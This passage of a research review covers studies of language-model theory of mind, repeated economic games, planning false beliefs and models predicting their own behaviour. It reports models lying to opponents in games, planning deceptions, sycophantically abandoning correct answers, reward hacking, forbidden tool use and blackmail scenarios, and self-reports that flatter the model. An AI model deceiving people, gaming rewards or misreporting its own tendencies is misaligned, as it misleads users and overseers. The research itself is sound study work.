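Whether the reasoning trace is part of theory of mind or a substitute for it depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Ackerman is particularly interested in models without a trace, because they have to work everything out in a single pass through the network. If they succeed, their weights may contain a way of modelling minds. Reasoning models often copy out the events and list what each player knows. They then have little left to do except choose an action, much like the models that received Ackerman's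 list.

But the model still has to write the list correctly. People also go through events step by step before they decide, so requiring an answer in a single pass may be unfairly strict. A follower of Dennett could attribute beliefs about B to the whole system, including its written reasoning, as long as this predicts what the system does. A representationalist would want to know whether the model acts on what it has written. Researchers could test this by editing the written reasoning to state that B saw the swap, then checking whether the model passes instead of telling B.

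Ackerman acknowledges that a reasoning trace may only produce text that triggers a memorised response. He points out that models did better on Self Knowledge when they called themselves "I" in the trace than when they used "you", which suggests that the perspective they take matters. Heavy use of "I" did not help, because the model kept insisting in some of these traces that it knew the answer. Extra belief changes affected reasoning models in the other conditions but not in Self Knowledge, so the models may have solved that condition without tracking beliefs as events unfolded.

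Traces also made models better at deception. A player who lies to an opponent loses half a point but can stop the other team from gaining a whole one. Without a trace, models rarely took this opportunity. In one such scenario, GPT-5-chat chose to pass, but when it reasoned in writing, it falsely told C that the bag held a brick instead of an apple. Ackerman suggests that the difference may come from working through the extra steps needed to see that a lie would help, rather than from understanding C's beliefs better. The latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors.

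### Levels of reasoning in economic games

Ackerman's scenarios are separate, so a player never has to adapt to another player's behavior over time. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested such adaptation by giving two repeated games to language models and 251 people.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by shirking if the employer does not inspect, and by working if the employer does. The employer is a computer program that adapts to the employee over 150 rounds.

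Sohail and colleagues compared several mathematical models of how a player might choose. In the simplest learning model, the player repeats whatever has paid off. A first-order player instead estimates the probability P that the employer will not inspect, and updates it after every round. A second-order player also considers how the employer will react to the player's own last move:

$$P_t=P_{t-1}+\eta\,(a-P_{t-1})+\kappa\,(b-Q_{t-1})$$

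- a is 1 if the employer did not inspect in the last round, and 0 if it did.
- b is 1 if the player worked in the last round, and 0 if the player shirked.
- Q is how likely the player thinks the employer considered it that the player would work.
- η and κ are weights that the researchers estimate from the player's choices. If κ is zero, the player is first-order.

Suppose P is 0.5, Q is 0.2, η is 0.3 and κ is 0.1, and that the player worked and the employer did not inspect. A first-order player raises P to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. A second-order player adds a further 0.1 × 0.8, which gives 0.73, because an employer who has just seen the employee work has less reason to inspect next time. Both kinds of player are now inclined to shirk, the second-order player more so.

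GPT-5 earned 0.533 per round in this game, about as much as people did (0.545). The second-order model fit both best.

In rock, paper, scissors, players faced programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, for 40 rounds each. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. It did better as the opponent became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. But the conditions favoured GPT-5. It could see a record of the last ten rounds, which people did not have, and it had no time limit, while people had three seconds to choose.

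### What a fitted level can show

A second-order model that wins the comparison predicts a player's choices better than the other candidates do, but this does not show that the player thinks that way. To check the fit, Sohail and colleagues used the winning models to simulate new games. The simulated people switched between working and shirking in 47.9% of rounds, close to the 45.5% observed in real people. The simulated GPT-5 switched in 42.6% of rounds, compared with 53.1% for the real GPT-5. The second-order model therefore missed something about how GPT-5 played, although it reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and how much it earned.

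People with a higher κ switched more often and earned more, as expected if κ measures second-order reasoning. Sohail and colleagues consider this comparison interpretable only for people, because copies of the same language model barely differ from one another.

The fitted level is also a poor guide to how well a player does. In rock, paper, scissors, the same type of model best fitted both people and the standard version of DeepSeek, but DeepSeek scored far lower. Sohail and colleagues also estimated how often each player reasoned exactly one level above the opponent, which is the best way to beat it. GPT-5 did this against all three opponents, but the copies that did it more often did not score significantly higher.

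Asking a language model to predict its opponent before each move raised its earnings in the inspection game, and its play was then usually best fit by a more sophisticated behavioral model. Better predictions cannot explain all of the gain, because Gemini 2.0 Flash earned more with the extra step even though its predictions were worse than chance. Some of the gain may have come from becoming less predictable, since groups that switched moves more often tended to earn more, and DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 had shirked almost every time without the extra step.

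### Planning what someone will believe

In both sets of games, players respond to beliefs that others already have. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) instead tested whether models could create a particular belief by controlling what someone sees. The model can move people and objects between rooms, put objects in containers and change their settings, but it cannot persuade anyone through conversation.

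For example, the goal might be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria, believing the laptop is in the break room when it is actually in reception. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, then move the laptop to reception. If it moves the laptop before she leaves, she will see this and the plan will fail.

The study used 600 tasks, some of which involved several beliefs at once or beliefs about other people's beliefs. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of all tasks and 79.5% of those involving a false belief, where people scored 54.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 47.5%. The 40 human participants used a visual version of the task because people had done worse than expected with text in a pilot. GPT-5's success rate varied more than people's when the setting of the same tasks changed, such as from a hospital to a wedding reception.

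Both models and people were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on a false-belief task were about a sixth of the odds on a true-belief task. If it achieved 90% of the true-belief goals, for example, it would achieve about 60% of the false-belief goals. To create a true belief, the model only has to make sure that a person sees the right thing, while for a false belief it also has to keep the person from seeing anything that would correct it.

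Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for safety, since models may be better at honest tasks than deceptive ones. But the difference arises because the deceptive tasks are harder, not because the models are reluctant to deceive. It was much smaller for GPT-5 than for most of the other models, and it may shrink further as models improve.

Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a story that achieved the goal and answered questions about it. This allows a direct comparison of literal and functional theory of mind. The table shows results for the false-belief tasks, calculated from the published counts:

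| Model | Answered all questions correctly | Achieved the goal | Achieved it when all answers were correct | Achieved it when an answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% | 51.5% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% | 81.7% | 72.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were much better at answering questions about beliefs than at causing those beliefs. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, but its answers on a task poorly predicted whether it could achieve the goal. In 74 tasks, it achieved the goal after getting at least one question wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks in that format. But each model attempted each version only once, so some of these mismatches may be due to chance.

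## Models predicting their own answers

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

A model can know different things about its own answers. Suppose a quiz asks when a designer joined a museum, and the model is going to answer "2003":

| Kind of self-knowledge | Question for the model | How researchers check the reply |
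|---|---|---|
| Predicting an answer | Which year will you give? | They ask the quiz question separately |
| Knowing whether it knows | Will your answer be right? | They compare the answer with the correct one |
| Reporting the cause of an answer | What made you choose that year? | They change the supposed cause and see whether the answer changes |

A model could predict that it will output "2003" without being able to judge whether that answer is correct. It could also correctly identify the answer as a guess and still be wrong about what produced it.

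### Training a model on its own answers

Most later work on self-prediction builds on or disputes an experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to answer questions about their own hypothetical behaviour. In one example, the model must name the second character of the response it would give if asked to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount". If it completes the sentence with "Fuji" in a separate conversation, the correct prediction is "u". The model has to predict without writing out any reasoning first.

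The researchers asked for a property of the response because a model could predict the whole response just by completing the sentence. Other properties included whether a number would be even and whether a choice would favour wealth. The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 examples from six sets of prompts, then tested its predictions of the same properties on six new sets. For example, a model might be trained on the second character of Wikipedia sentences and then be tested on the second character of an animal's name.

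Binder and colleagues also trained a second model on the same record of the first model's answers:

| Model that gave the answers | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The baseline always predicts the most common answer to each type of question, so it would be right 80% of the time for a model that gives even numbers 80% of the time. Before training, GPT-4o predicted itself with 32.6% accuracy, only slightly above its baseline. Some of the later improvement may come from models refusing less often, because before training they refused about half of the hypothetical questions and the researchers counted refusals as errors.

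This problem hardly affects the comparison between the two trained models. If all the useful information were in the record, neither model should have a consistent advantage in predicting itself. Each had one, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. A shortage of examples is also unlikely to explain it, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama improved little after about 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues concluded that the models had privileged access to information about themselves, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

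The models also learned something about how their answers varied, although the training examples contained only their most likely answers. Suppose a model, when asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict a 70% chance that the second character is "a". On a test of this kind, Llama's probabilities were off by an average of 8.7 percentage points after training on itself, compared with 21.3 after cross-training. The advantage was unclear for some other properties, such as whether Llama's choice would match an ethical stance.

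### Changed behaviour and longer answers

If a model had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should become outdated when its behaviour changes. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and trained it again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

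This is only indirect evidence of privileged access. Claude's answers contained information about how GPT-4o would now behave, and this test did not use a second model to check how much an outsider could have inferred from them.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may use self-simulation, in which the network works out "Fuji" internally and then extracts the "u". Its predictions would then change whenever its answers did. Self-simulation would also explain why models did badly when the answer was long, since a model cannot go through all the steps of writing a story before it starts its prediction. Models generally could not beat the baseline at predicting the name of a story's main character, the length of a response or whether a film review would be positive. Most models also failed to predict whether their answer to a question would be correct.

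Sometimes a model predicted its own behavior well, but no better than another model did. Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", with 74.5% accuracy against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o predicted Llama's reaction with 76.5% accuracy. A developer could use either forecast, but Llama's accuracy is not evidence of privileged access.

Even where a model has an advantage in predicting its own answers, researchers disagree about whether to call it introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires representations that are about the model's own internal states. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review uses its internal states, but nobody takes this as evidence that it inspects them. Self-simulation could work the same way, with the network doing its usual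 computation and then one more step. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets Binder and colleagues' result as self-modelling that draws on a model's own learned abstractions, without explicit awareness of how it processes information.

### The similarity objection

A model may also predict itself best because no other model resembles it as closely. Suppose GPT-4o would complete the sentence about a mountain with "Everest". When it predicts Llama's answer, it may rely on its own habits and lean towards "v", even after training on Llama's record. Llama also relies on its own habits, but they lead it to the right prediction, "u", because the answer is its own.

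Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models have an advantage in predicting their own answers beyond what similarity between models would produce. They used 21 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. Some differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training, so they were very similar.

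The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences in which only one sentence was grammatical, and measured its preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences themselves. The other uses its reply to a question such as which sentence is better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible replies:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\ln P(S_1)-\ln P(S_2),\qquad \Delta_{\text{asked}}=\ln P(\text{“1”})-\ln P(\text{“2”})$$

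Here S₁ and S₂ are the two sentences. If a model assigns the first sentence four times the probability of the second, its direct preference is ln 4, or 1.39. If it replies "1" with probability 0.6 and "2" with probability 0.4, its stated preference is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Song and colleagues averaged over both orders of the sentences and calculated how closely each model's stated preferences followed its own direct preferences and those of every other model.

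They controlled for similarity by grouping pairs of models by relationship, from nearly identical to unrelated, and separately by correlating the models' direct preferences with each other. With either control, a model's stated preferences followed its own probabilities no more closely than similarity would predict. Correlations within a single model were only about 0.03 higher than those between unrelated models, and were not significantly different from those between more closely related models.

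In a second experiment, Song and colleagues asked models which of two words better continued a passage, using Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. They again found no additional advantage for a model's own probabilities, even among the largest models.

### How far this answers Binder and colleagues

A self-simulating model could also show no advantage beyond similarity. Suppose model A consults its own probabilities imperfectly, so that its stated and direct preferences correlate at 0.9, and its direct preferences correlate with model B's at 0.8. If the errors are unrelated, A's stated preferences will correlate with B's direct preferences at about 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Similarity then accounts for the whole difference between 0.9 and 0.72, even though A did consult its own probabilities.

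The low correlations are therefore more informative than the missing advantage. In the grammar experiment, they never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model that could accurately reproduce its own preferences should do much better. But the questions were about English, not what the model would write. A model could reasonably answer from what it had learned about grammar, and its answer would then differ from its probabilities even if it could have predicted them.

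Song and colleagues therefore show that these models' judgements about language are not reliable reports of their own probabilities. They do not show that Binder and colleagues' fine-tuned models lacked privileged access, and acknowledge that fine-tuning may explain the different results. One of Binder and colleagues' comparisons is also some evidence that similarity is not the full explanation. GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, predicted GPT-4 with only 36.2%. However, OpenAI publishes too little about the two models for outsiders to tell how closely they are related.

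A stronger test would fine-tune a very similar model on the first model's record and check whether it predicted the first model equally well. Another option is to use the same model throughout and vary only what it has just done. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses this design for judgements of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The model judges the temperature of a sentence either just after generating it or when shown only the prompt and the finished sentence. Similarity between models could not explain a difference between these conditions, because both use the same model.

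Two later studies found that models had no advantage in interpreting records of their own behaviour. *The Quine Test* (2026) found that a model's description of its own behaviour and an outside observer's description were equally useful to other models when both writers had the same information. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model made better use of a model's past behaviour than the model itself did. Both studies tested what models can infer from a record, so they do not show whether a model can predict its own short answers by simulating them.

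### Deciding whether to answer

Models learn from human writing about inner life, so they may produce convincing self-descriptions that aren't based on their internal states. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore inferred self-knowledge from models' choices, as researchers do with animals. In his Delegate Game, a model is first shown how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, to get as many correct answers as possible for the team. If the model has self-knowledge, it should keep the questions it can answer and delegate the rest.

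The relevant information here is whatever the models learned in training, which Ackerman measured by giving them the same questions beforehand. By contrast, models in the ask, tell or pass game lacked information because they had left the room.

A model could also succeed by delegating questions that look difficult for anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, question length, the proportion of non-letter characters and, for one set of questions, human difficulty ratings. For models whose token probabilities were available, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would answer correctly. He then calculated the remaining correlation between the model's earlier success on a question and its decision to answer it.

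Many of the models showed some self-knowledge, but the highest correlation between earlier success and decisions, across 17 models and four sets of questions, was 0.3. Earlier success therefore accounted for at most 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in decisions that the controls had not explained. Entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty that is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the answers, gave correlations of up to nearly 0.5, or about 25% of that variation. Entropy is fairer to a model that is confidently wrong, because it tests whether the model acts on its confidence, even if that confidence is unjustified.

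The scores also depend on a model's willingness to delegate. Some models rarely delegated, even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly. Others relied on misleading cues, for example by delegating questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than either member would have been alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

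The similarity objection applies here too. A question that makes one model uncertain probably makes similar models uncertain, for reasons that Ackerman's controls may not capture. Researchers could check whether a model's decisions correlate more strongly with its own uncertainty than with the uncertainty of a very similar model.

### Avoiding one's own answer

Ackerman designed the Second Chance Game to test whether models can anticipate their own answers. A model is given a multiple-choice question it has answered before, without its earlier answer. It is told that the answer was wrong, whether or not this is true, and asked for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have answered.

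Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording changes, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, which explained that the earlier response had been lost. The score is the increase in the proportion of changed answers from the neutral version to the game, divided by the largest possible increase. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, it scores (50 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.375. Many recent models scored above zero, but the best made only about half of the changes they should have.

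Choosing at random among four options would change the answer 75% of the time without any self-knowledge, so Ackerman checked how the models chose. A model that avoids its own first choice should usually switch to its second, which would happen a third of the time by chance. It should also not become more uncertain about its answer, as it might if it were only adding noise. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on these experiments, gives figures for four models on science questions and general factual questions:

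| Model | Switched to its second choice, science | Switched to its second choice, facts | Change in entropy, science | Change in entropy, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.7% | 70.8% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 73.1% | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% | 60.6% | +0.19 | +0.30 |
| Grok 3 | 71.1% | 60.5% | +0.10 | +0.18 |

All four switched to their second choice more often than chance, but only the two GPT models did so without becoming more uncertain. In the full study, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both sets of questions that ruled out every alternative strategy Ackerman considered.

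Another strategy could produce the same pattern. A model that learns an earlier answer was wrong may conclude that the question is a trick and avoid the most obvious option, which for most questions would also be its own first choice. Ackerman found that models changed their answers more often when they had originally been uncertain, although a model should find a confident answer easier to predict and therefore to avoid. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling the model that a different model had given the wrong answer. A model that was only avoiding obvious options would behave the same as when it was told the wrong answer was its own.

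### Reporting the cause of an answer

Neither of Ackerman's games requires a model to know why it chose something. When the Delegate Game prompt allowed explanations, Claude Opus 4.1 gave reasons for its decisions that often contradicted one another. People also invent explanations for their behaviour, so a plausible reason is weak evidence that the speaker knows the cause.

Researchers can check a model's report of what caused its decision if they set the cause themselves. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision. The models then reported these weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from the questions. But Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have stored facts about their own preferences during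 training and reported those, rather than observing the decision as they made it.

Another way to check a model's explanation is to change the prompt. If a detail determined the answer, removing that detail should change the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims that a detail determined an answer, both for their own answers and for each other's. Training made each model much better at judging new claims about its own answers, but the other model did at least as well on those claims after training on the same data.

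A model can therefore learn to explain its behaviour more accurately without any privileged access. Results are mixed in similar tests, in which the prompt includes a hint that may influence the answer. Binder and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction in these tests, but Li and colleagues found one in 2026. Model size may also matter. The advantages that Binder and colleagues found in other tests were clearest in Llama 70B and the GPT-4 models and almost absent in GPT-3.5, so the result for two models with 8 billion parameters may not hold for larger ones.

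## Self-descriptions compared with generic predictions

Developers usually care more about a model's tendencies, such as how often it will drop a correct answer when a user disagrees, than about its next reply. A model can describe such a tendency correctly without any knowledge specific to itself, because AI assistants behave alike in many situations and models are trained on a great deal of text about them. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar) therefore asks models the same questions about themselves and about AI agents in general.

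### Scoring a prediction

In the study's sycophancy test, a model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam with 57 subjects. The user then insists that a different option is right. Each subject is a condition, and its rate is the proportion of initially correct answers that the model abandons. The researchers separately ask the model how often it would change its answer in each subject. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. These invented figures show what it rewards:

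| Subject | Measured rate | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| History | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Physics | 50% | 20% | 30% |

Forecast A has a correlation of 1, although it is 20 percentage points too low on average. Forecast B is closer, with an average error of 13 points, but it does not distinguish between subjects, so its correlation is undefined. Blandfort and Pawar count it as zero. Llama 3.3 70B made a forecast like B when it predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject. After it saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.20. The average rates of the other models, which use no self-description from Llama, correlated with its behaviour at 0.37.

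Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen prediction methods on nine evaluations. Besides sycophancy, these cover:

- accuracy on the exam questions
- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- reward hacking, where a model picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points
- lying under pressure
- the use of forbidden tools
- an airline agent's violations of company policy
- how often that agent hands customers over to a human
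- extreme scenarios in which an agent can resort to blackmail

The twelve model entries come from six laboratories. Six of the entries are small or medium-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

Every measured rate contains some random error because it comes from a limited number of questions, at most 20 per subject in the sycophancy test. The noise ceiling is the correlation a perfect forecast could be expected to reach despite this error. The researchers simulated pairs of repeated measurements, calculated how well each pair agreed (the reliability), and took the square root, which is the same limit Lin describes. They excluded any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling below about 0.71.

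They also chose each method's settings on one set of conditions and scored the method once on another. For sycophancy, they used 34 subjects for development and held out 23 for the test. One finding changed on the held-out conditions. In the development data, models seemed to predict themselves better than they predicted other models, by 0.17 on exam accuracy and 0.21 on forbidden tools. On the held-out conditions, these differences were 0.03 and −0.11.

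### How much there is to know

A model can only demonstrate self-knowledge where its behaviour differs from that of other models. To estimate how much it differs, let r be the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and let c be the noise ceiling. Random error in the model's rates shrinks the correlation by a factor of about c, so r/c estimates what it would be without that error. Its square is the share of the variation that the other models' average accounts for. The rest is specific to the model:

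$$\text{model-specific share}=1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

In the sycophancy test, r averaged 0.67. With a hypothetical ceiling of 0.90, the share would be 1 − (0.67/0.90)², or about 0.45. For Llama 3.3 70B, whose r was 0.37, it would be about 0.83.

The estimated share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models tend to do badly on the same subjects. Even a model with complete knowledge of its own weaknesses could barely improve on a forecast based on other models. A failed self-prediction is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge, and a successful one could come entirely from general knowledge. For the airline agent's policy violations, the share was about 0.97. Other models' behavior is almost no help in predicting these violations, so a failed self-prediction is better evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge, as long as it had the information it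 needed to make a forecast.

The share is an upper limit on what a model could report, since the model may be unable to detect some of its own peculiarities. The share also depends on which other models are in the pool. Adding a close relative of the model would raise r and lower the share without any change to the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use the share to rank the evaluations, not as an exact measurement.

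### Answers about oneself and about AI agents

The table shows average correlations with the target model's measured behaviour:

| Source of the prediction | Information given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Exact test items | +0.24 |
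| The model, about AI agents in general | Exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | Exact test items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | None needed | +0.53 |

Answers scored higher when the model saw the items, but not when it was asked about itself instead of about AI agents in general. With the items, its answers about itself scored 0.03 lower than its answers about AI agents in general (95% confidence interval: 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher).

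The 0.35 for other models' answers partly reflects averaging, which cancels out some of the errors in individual forecasts. A fairer test compares each model's answers with every model's behaviour, one at a time. On average, the answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with that of other models. The result was similar when the six smaller models read records of their own and each other's past behaviour. They predicted themselves no better (0.24) than they predicted the others (0.25).

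A model might still draw on self-knowledge to answer the generic question if it imagines what it would do itself. The development data showed some sign of this. When a model saw the exam questions and predicted how a different, named model would do, its predictions fitted its own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading a question may have triggered the model's usual processing, much as in the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues propose. But if this gave models much information about themselves, their answers should have fitted their own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour. The difference on the held-out conditions was only 0.02.

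The models may still have a small amount of self-knowledge. After controlling for the other models' average behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar found that self-predictions made with the exact items still correlated with behaviour at 0.12 (95% confidence interval: 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this correlation came from the tests of demographic bias and sycophancy. It could also reflect a general understanding of the items that the other models' average did not capture.

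### The flattering bias

Models did predict different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves, and models given the exact items predicted rates 9 points lower. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models given a description predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test results, so they had not preregistered it.

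Part of the difference may arise because models interpret "Would you?" as a request for a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and a question about a typical assistant as a request for an estimate. In a development test that changed only who the question was about, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the question was about the model itself, compared with 49% when it was about an AI assistant.

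Models' self-reports can be both more flattering and more accurate than their answers about AI agents in general. For reward hacking, self-reports based on a description were only 2 points too low, while the answers about AI agents in general were 31 points above the models' own measured rates. For the forbidden tools, however, self-reports based on a description were 42 points too low.

Models might also know their rates but avoid admitting them. To test this, the researchers borrowed a method from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model says how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, but not which ones, and the researchers compare its counts with and without the sensitive item. On the six smaller models, the estimates had an average correlation of zero with behaviour. Asking which of two situations would make the model more likely to act gave a higher correlation, 0.22. However,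 the researchers did not ask a matching question about AI agents in general, so this improvement could come from general knowledge.

### Larger models

The three frontier models were not detectably better than the smaller models at describing themselves. On four evaluations without long interactions, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which does not rule out a modest advantage. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam accuracy tended to give better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries, this could be due to chance.

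Reasoning helped some models with predictions in general. It improved GPT-5.5's item-based predictions about itself from 0.21 to 0.35, but improved its answers about AI agents in general more, from 0.18 to 0.46. The reasoning probably helped it work out what the items would lead an AI assistant to do.

### Training on a model's own record

Fine-tuning can teach a model about its tendencies, but it can also change them. Suppose a model gives in 40% of the time, and researchers train it to say so. If the training raises its actual rate to 55%, the model now reports its old rate. Training it on the new rate could shift its behaviour again.

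Blandfort and Pawar found such shifts when they trained four models on records of how often the models answered "yes" to different kinds of questions. They measured each model's bias towards "yes" by how much more often it claimed a behaviour when claiming it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Training changed this bias by about 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B but only 5 in Gemma 4 31B. The models still learned something about themselves. After a variant of this training that used only each model's difference from the average, Llama's predictions correlated at 0.84 with its newly measured bias, up from 0.47.

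The training did not lead to broad improvement on other behaviours. On demographic bias, Llama's self-report score rose by 0.22, but the score for predicting Llama from the other models' average also rose, by 0.13. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge may therefore have come from Llama becoming more like the other models.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' training on single answers. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while its self-reports about its tendencies hardly changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a network already computes its answer when it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect the prediction to that information, but no single pass through the network computes how often the model gives in across hundreds of prompts. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not examine the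 models' activations.

### How far the result extends

The generic questions do less well under other definitions of accuracy. Self-reports had a slightly lower average error than answers about AI agents in general, at 25 versus 27 percentage points when models had only a description and 23 versus 24 when they had the exact items. The average of other models' self-reports had an error of 23 points, which is still slightly lower than the error of a model's own report from a description.

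Correlation also cannot measure whether a model correctly predicts that it will never do something. GPT-5.5 denied that it would use a forbidden tool, and it never did in the held-out conditions. The researchers excluded this case because its rate of forbidden tool use did not vary between conditions, so there were no differences to predict. The denial was correct, but every model gave the same one, including those that did use the tools, so it does not show that GPT-5.5 knew anything that set it apart from the others.

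The agent evaluations have a more serious limitation, because even the "exact items" show only the opening state of a long interaction. The model would also have to predict what the simulated customer says and how the conversation develops. Models shown the opening state scored only 0.11 on the airline policy test, which should have been the best place to look for self-knowledge because it had the highest model-specific share. However, each correlation was based on just seven conditions. The evidence against self-knowledge is stronger for the bias and sycophancy tests, where models saw everything that defined a condition and their behaviour still differed considerably.

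### Stated and revealed preferences

Other studies compare what models say they value with what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines stated preferences as the principles a model expresses in reply to general questions, and revealed preferences as the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that *Alignment Revisited* found the two diverged substantially. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers about their preferences to predict their choices in the final round of games, where they no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would earn.

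The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They had five frontier models choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients, and ranked the recipients by how often each model preferred them. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on where to donate. The rankings correlated with the advice at 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to advise on recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

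Preferences had much less influence on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues gave models reading questions for which correct answers would earn money for a recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, but by less than 1 percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no difference. They also found no effect on longer agentic tasks, which is consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's results on writing.

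Two other studies that Blandfort and Pawar cite as positive evidence give weaker support for self-reports. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, linked values to risky behaviour, but they inferred those values from models' choices in dilemmas. When they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of 16 values mattered more, the stated rankings correlated with the rankings inferred from choices at −0.12 and −0.32. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in their choices. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the stated rankings were uninformative rather than reliably reversed. Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in what they describe as an interim note, *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, found that value rankings matched most models' behaviour in a small set of comparisons. However, rewording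 borderline requests to appeal to a model's preferred values generally did not change whether it refused them.

According to Blandfort and Pawar, earlier studies on both sides lacked a baseline that predicts behaviour without consulting the model under test. As other controls, Slama and colleagues asked models to rank the recipients alphabetically, to check that the models could follow ranking instructions, and tested reading accuracy without mentioning a recipient. Neither control shows whether the preferences are specific to a model. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, reports that preferences were "generally pretty similar across models". As in the similarity objection, another model's ranking might then predict a model's advice almost as well as the model's own ranking does.

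Slama and colleagues' main finding does not depend on the missing baseline, since a preference that all models share can still affect the advice users receive. But the high correlations are not evidence that each model knows something distinctive about itself. The two rankings may also agree partly because asking which recipient a model prefers is very similar to asking which one it would recommend. The study collected rankings and advice from all five models, so researchers could test for self-knowledge by checking whether each model's ranking predicts its own advice better than the other four models' rankings do.

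## Self-reports checked against a known internal state

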